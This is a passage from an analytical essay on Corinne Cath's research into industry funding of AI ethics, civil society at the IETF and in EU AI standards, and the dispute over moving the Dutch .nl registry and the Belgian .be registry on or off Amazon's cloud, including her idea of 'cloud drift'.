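The simplest response is to turn the money down, but Cath and Keyes point out that not everyone can. There is little funding for AI ethics outside the large companies, and community groups have more urgent uses for their own money. Senior academics can more easily survive the damage that company money does to their reputations than junior ones. Another option is to take the money and still criticise the company. They think this might work once or twice before funders talk to each other and stop inviting the researcher, and perhaps the researcher's students.

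Cath and Keyes settle on "feminist refusal", an idea from the political theorist Bonnie Honig that treats refusal as a temporary, purposeful tactic rather than a way to stay morally pure. On this view, nobody is outside relations of power, so researchers should consider how their choice affects others, especially those with less power. They should make the decision with colleagues, students and mentors they trust, and revisit it as the consequences become clear. Someone who accepts company money might study the limits of what the company is willing to change, or involve people affected by its products in designing the research. Cath and Keyes also ask tenured academics to be more open about their dealings with industry, because they have the least to lose.

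Feminist refusal allows for the different risks that a doctoral student and a professor face. But it is compatible with either accepting or rejecting the money, so it is hard to say what would count as a wrong decision. A researcher could accept grants for years and describe every one as tactical. The suggestion to study a company's limits would also have been difficult to follow in Cath's case, where her senior colleagues resisted even raising the business model. It would help if researchers wrote down in advance which restrictions would make them leave, and published their findings about those restrictions.

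Cath and Keyes see money from foundations and governments as part of the answer. They cite the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded with support from several non-profit foundations. They also warn against assuming that non-profit money is automatically good for a community. Cath received such money herself. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, gave her a full doctoral scholarship, and the Ford Foundation funded her final year. In her thesis she thanks three people for the Ford money and for "believing in my vision of public interest technology work".

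The Ford Foundation does not sell the technology Cath studied, so its conflict of interest is much smaller than a social media company's. But a foundation also chooses which people and questions to support, and in Cath's account, companies shape research mainly through that kind of choice. Her criticism of the advocates suggests that she didn't soften her findings to please supporters of public-interest technology, but it can't show which other projects went without funding. The US government grant behind HRPC is clearer evidence that funders other than companies can shape advocacy, because its terms helped decide which human rights the advocates worked on first.

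## How civil society can take part and keep its independence

At the end of her thesis, Cath-Speth writes that the IETF's culture could crowd out the human rights work because the advocates were taking part. They had to adapt to be heard, and adapting changed what they asked for. She therefore wants civil society to put more effort into the laws, markets and politics around a technology. But she doesn't tell advocates to leave technical forums, because they need to know the engineers' ideas well before they can offer better ones.

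### Advice to advocates, the IETF and governments

Cath-Speth thinks the advocates neglected outsiders such as public procurement offices, which could, for example, refuse to buy equipment that lacks a privacy feature. No IETF working group can apply that kind of pressure. She also wants advocates to develop their own visions of what the internet should be, instead of looking for values they share with engineers. She finds Black, feminist and queer perspectives especially promising.

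Cath asks the IETF to set up more accountable ways of answering civil society's demands, and to admit that political commitments guide its priorities. She tells policymakers and scholars that infrastructure companies will not reliably protect the public interest unless somebody makes them. She calls for democratic oversight but leaves open which measures would work.

This advice follows from her account of what went wrong, but she had little evidence that the alternative works better. The advocates she studied spent most of their effort inside the IETF, so she saw few attempts to press it from outside. The call for new visions is also hard for a small NGO to act on, because she doesn't say how to turn a vision into a demand that a company or regulator could meet.

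### What a guide for newcomers can fix

Many NGOs have the more basic problem of not knowing how to get into these bodies. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wrote *Practical guidance on engaging with internet standardisation and governance bodies* (2025) for them. The guide covers the IETF, ICANN, the International Telecommunication Union and the Internet Governance Forum, where people from around the world discuss internet policy. It explains how each body works, the formal and informal ways in, and any rules on eligibility, fees and language. It builds on earlier work by ARTICLE 19 and other NGOs.

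Such guidance helps NGOs make better use of a forum's open rules, and its advice on informal routes may help them with the unwritten ones. But it can't cover the cost of three trips a year or make engineers answer comments they consider a distraction. Cath's account suggests that if a guide brings in more NGOs while the forum's habits stay the same, more of them will face the pressure to adapt.

In European AI policy, even the formal rules are harder for an NGO to use. The EU's AI Act relies on standards from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to spell out many of its requirements for high-risk systems. Once the EU publishes the reference of such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. National standards bodies are the voting members of CEN and CENELEC, so an NGO usually has to work through a national committee or a European umbrella organisation.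 Under the Act, participants must seek a balanced representation of interests, but there is no quota for civil society.

Cath's warning that the EU increasingly relies on standards bodies to achieve its regulatory aims is especially relevant to AI standards. Engineers could ignore RFC 8280 without legal consequences, but a weak AI standard could make it easier for companies to comply with the law. We can't tell from her fieldwork how these European committees treat NGOs, but it gives us reason to look at whose objections change the text as well as who has a seat.

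### The dispute over the Dutch domain registry

A dispute in the Netherlands is a better test of outside pressure. SIDN, a non-profit foundation that keeps the register of more than six million .nl domain names, had run its services in-house for decades. In January 2024 it announced that it would move part of its operations to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and software over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three dominant cloud companies, or hyperscalers.

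DutchNews' *Criticism as Dutch domain registry plans move to Amazon cloud* (2024) reported that Bert Hubert, a technology entrepreneur and cybersecurity expert, opposed the plan on the radio. In February he and Cath published a joint objection in Tech Policy Press. They argued that SIDN was speeding up European businesses' drift to American firms by loudly claiming that Europe had no suitable provider. They also suggested that SIDN might have a commercial motive. It was working on registry software with CIRA, its Canadian counterpart, and hoped to offer it as a service to others, which would require a worldwide cloud to reach customers around the world.

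In *Why the AWS public cloud is our preferred option*, SIDN denied that the choice was commercial and called its partnership with CIRA a separate decision. Its aging equipment was taking up staff time it wanted to spend on security and the domain name system. SIDN planned to move only the system for registering names and updating registrations. The domain name system would stay out of AWS, and .nl websites would keep working even if AWS failed worldwide. SIDN would store the data in Frankfurt and Dublin, encrypt it and hold the only keys. It also promised to use open-source technology so it could change providers later.

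SIDN agreed not to take any irreversible steps while the government investigated. In January 2025 the government let the move go ahead on a smaller scale. According to SIDN (2025), a review of the market found that no Dutch or European provider could fully meet its requirements. But according to the government's letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the reviewers relied on public information and interviews, did not verify what providers had published, and were not asked to question SIDN's criteria.

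The most important change followed advice from the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service. A Dutch provider would host the database behind the zone file, the list the rest of the internet uses to find .nl names. SIDN could then generate and publish that list without AWS. In *Clouds Over Public Infrastructure*, Cath (2025) reports that many experts dismissed the new safeguards as "mustard after the meal", a Dutch expression for help that comes too late. This seems harsh, since SIDN did not expect to launch the new system for another year.

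Cath also writes that parliament then unanimously halted the migration in March 2025, but the text of the motion is milder. In *Motie van het lid Kathmann c.s*, Kathmann, Six Dijkstra and Buijsse (2025) declared that the whole .nl chain should run in the Netherlands and asked the government to discuss with SIDN and Dutch providers how to bring back the part going to Amazon. That August, the minister confirmed in a letter, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025), that SIDN could still move part of the system to AWS.

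The motion did start a search for an alternative. Sixteen Dutch providers came to a meeting in May 2025, and twelve of them then held individual talks with SIDN. SIDN's *Constructive talks with Dutch cloud service providers* reported that it would continue with three, with the aim of eventually returning the system to a Dutch company, which it said "was always our intention". SIDN's later *Update on discussions with 3 Dutch cloud service providers* said that the three still had work to do before they could fully meet its requirements.

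SIDN still intended to use AWS in late 2026. That June, Computable's *Hoe SIDN ondanks politieke druk toch naar AWS gaat* (2026), an advertorial for a security conference, called the result a refinement of the original plan rather than a change of course. SIDN had first meant to finish the migration at the end of 2025. Realtime Register's *SIDN Announces New Hello Registry Migration Date* reported that SIDN had again postponed the launch of the new registration system, from 1 September to 3 November 2026.

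### How much did the critics cause?

Cath writes that the political escalation "emerged from our initial challenge to SIDN", and takes it as proof that resistance to the hyperscalers is possible. The dates don't fit her account of its origin well, because Kathmann, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2024) filed their questions to the government, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, on 31 January, nine days before Cath and Hubert's article appeared. Hubert's radio interview may have had an earlier influence, but SIDN's announcement had already caused concern elsewhere.

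Others campaigned too. The Dutch hosting industry, whose members stood to gain business, wanted SIDN to give a Dutch company priority for the main system, as Computable reported. Internet Society Netherlands wrote an open letter against the move, with support from Waag Futurelab, a Dutch research organisation. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 made dependence on American companies a much larger political issue. Cath and Hubert probably helped keep the issue under discussion, but nobody can separate their effect from the rest.

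The campaign as a whole achieved more than the advocates' attempt to get engineers to adopt RFC 8280. It contributed to a year of investigation, after which SIDN kept a critical database away from Amazon. MPs could question ministers, who could press SIDN, so the critics did not have to win over its engineers. This gives some support to Cath's advice to work on the politics around a technology.

The SIDN case is weaker support for expecting the same at the IETF. SIDN serves one country and has a formal agreement with its government, but no minister has comparable influence over a body that writes voluntary standards for the whole world. The critics also had powerful allies who had their own reasons to support them, and an NGO raising a less popular concern couldn't count on such allies.

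### Cloud drift

Cath thinks a move to a hyperscaler can damage an institution even if no foreign government ever interferes, while most politicians worried about what the United States might do with control over Dutch infrastructure. *Cloud drift* (Cath, 2026) takes its title from her term for the slow change in an institution's skills, control and purpose as it moves, or prepares to move, to a hyperscaler's cloud. She bases the idea on documents and 13 interviews about SIDN.

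The first change is in expertise, as staff who know a particular cloud displace those who know the institution's own network and its public task. ARTICLE 19's *Netherlands*, a summary of the paper, describes long-serving engineers who could "just pick up the phone" to colleagues at other organisations when something went wrong. Such people leave or lose influence. Control also changes, because the live systems run on the terms of the cloud company, which sets prices and decides which services remain available. Finally, the institution's purpose shifts. Cath argues that SIDN came to value growth and market performance over its public role, and began to act like a software vendor.

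The evidence is strongest for the change in expertise. Cath observed that SIDN was already looking for AWS specialists before the move, at the expense of people with broader technical skills. SIDN predicted the opposite, that outsourcing routine work would give its staff more time for the domain name system. The paper appeared in May 2026, before the planned launch of the new system, which was too early to show which forecast was right. A comparison of SIDN's staff and their duties a few years after the move would be more informative.

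The loss of control stems partly from contract and design, so establishing it does not require a long study. The loss is smaller than under the original plan because the zone file's database stays with a Dutch provider.

Cath's argument about purpose has a problem of cause and effect. SIDN joined CIRA's software platform in October 2023, three months before it announced the move to AWS. Cath and Hubert suggested in their article that plans to sell software might have led SIDN to choose a global cloud, in which case the change of purpose would have come first. SIDN has since become a supplier to others. In November 2026 the Faroe Islands chose the platform, now called Hello Registry, for their more than 10,000 domain names, according to Domain Brief's *Die Färöer verlegen .fo auf die Registry-Plattform von CIRA und SIDN* (2026). The two registries say they want to share development costs,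 a reasonable aim for non-profits. Neither the order of events nor the new customer shows that AWS changed SIDN's priorities.

Cath writes that the pattern "likely" extends to universities, media organisations, governments and civil society. She studied only a registry, so this is conjecture for NGOs. A registry's authority comes largely from running infrastructure well, whereas most NGOs never ran much of their own. An NGO that keeps its files with Microsoft might still depend on that company's prices and rules, or hesitate to criticise a supplier it can't easily leave. These effects seem plausible, but it would take a study of NGOs to show how common they are.

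In 2026 Cath also prepared a talk on cloud drift for the HRPC group. Her main point in the slides was that internet governance organisations will struggle to fulfil their public missions once they move core functions to the cloud. She evidently still thinks it is worth making this case in technical forums too.

### Leaving Amazon

DNS Belgium, which manages the .be domain, has instead decided to leave AWS, where it has run its registration system since 2017. It announced the decision in December 2025 and chose the French provider Scaleway a year later. Its security chief, Kristof Tuyteleers, told Aussems (2026), in *DNS Belgium sets an example*, that it was happy with Amazon's service but could no longer justify hosting such a critical system with an American company. DNS Belgium had found about fifteen independent European providers.

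Tweakers' *Infrastructuur achter .be-domeinen draait in 2027 op Franse Scaleway-servers* (2026) contrasted this with SIDN's claim that no good European alternative existed. The two registries searched the market at different times and may have had different requirements. Still, DNS Belgium's list makes SIDN's claim look weaker, particularly because the Dutch government's review didn't question SIDN's criteria.

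The two smaller Belgian domains, .brussels and .vlaanderen, will move in the first half of 2027. Domain Brief's *DNS Belgium verlegt die Registrierung von .be von AWS zu Scaleway* (2026) reported that .be will follow at an unspecified date and that some less critical processes will stay on AWS for now.

ARTICLE 19 welcomed the decision as a sign that "cloud drift is not destiny". The decision also counts against a strong version of Cath's theory, because after nine years with a hyperscaler, DNS Belgium still had the expertise to compare alternatives and plan its departure, and enough sense of its public role to want to leave.

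Other institutions may find it harder to leave the cloud. RIPE NCC, the regional registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Asia, dropped its cloud-first plan because of the political risk. CyberMaterial reported that RIPE NCC now has to rebuild infrastructure after years of limited capital investment. An institution can reverse such a plan, but doing so probably costs more the longer it neglects its own equipment.

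### Why Cath objects to "digital sovereignty"

DNS Belgium and the Dutch parliament both wanted digital sovereignty, meaning national or European control over digital infrastructure, but Cath doesn't think this should be the goal. She considers the idea rooted in "nationalistic, militaristic thinking", and argues that cloud drift comes from the cloud's commercial model, wherever the provider is based. A European company would still set the prices and want its customers to buy more, so she rejects both a "sovereign" version of AWS and a copy of it with a European label.

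Cath has the same doubt about larger plans such as EuroStack, a proposal by the digital policy expert Francesca Bria and colleagues. It calls for a European fund of 10 billion euros and for public bodies to favour European technology. Cath shares many of the concerns behind it but thinks it leaves the economics of computing largely unchanged. She prefers the argument in open letters from academics in Utrecht and Amsterdam, who wrote that moving to the cloud turns universities from producers of technical knowledge into consumers of services.

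Her objection is hard to reconcile with her NGO's praise for DNS Belgium, which left Amazon for geopolitical reasons and chose Scaleway, another commercial cloud. If the commercial model causes the drift, this move should do little to stop it. Cath could answer that a smaller provider has less power over its customers, and that DNS Belgium will keep operating the platforms itself. But then the provider's size and the contract's terms matter more than they should under Cath's general argument about commercial clouds.

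She also gives too little weight to the problem sovereignty is meant to solve. DNS Belgium's general manager, Philip Du Bois, feared that the United States might impose restrictions or tariffs on cloud services. Using a European provider reduces that risk even if it doesn't improve the institution's culture.

As at the IETF, the argument that won allies for civil society narrowed what those allies were willing to discuss. Cath admits that the language of sovereignty mobilised opposition effectively, much as talking about speed and privacy got engineers to listen to the advocates. But Dutch MPs asked which country the registry's computers should be in, while Cath wanted them to ask how the cloud would change SIDN.

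In her own alternative, Cath first asks whether institutions need so much computing. The registry DNS Belgium handles about 36,000 registrations and changes a day, or roughly one every two and a half seconds, so it is unlikely to need a hyperscaler for that volume. Security and reliability are harder to provide on a small budget, and SIDN gave them as its main reasons for choosing Amazon.
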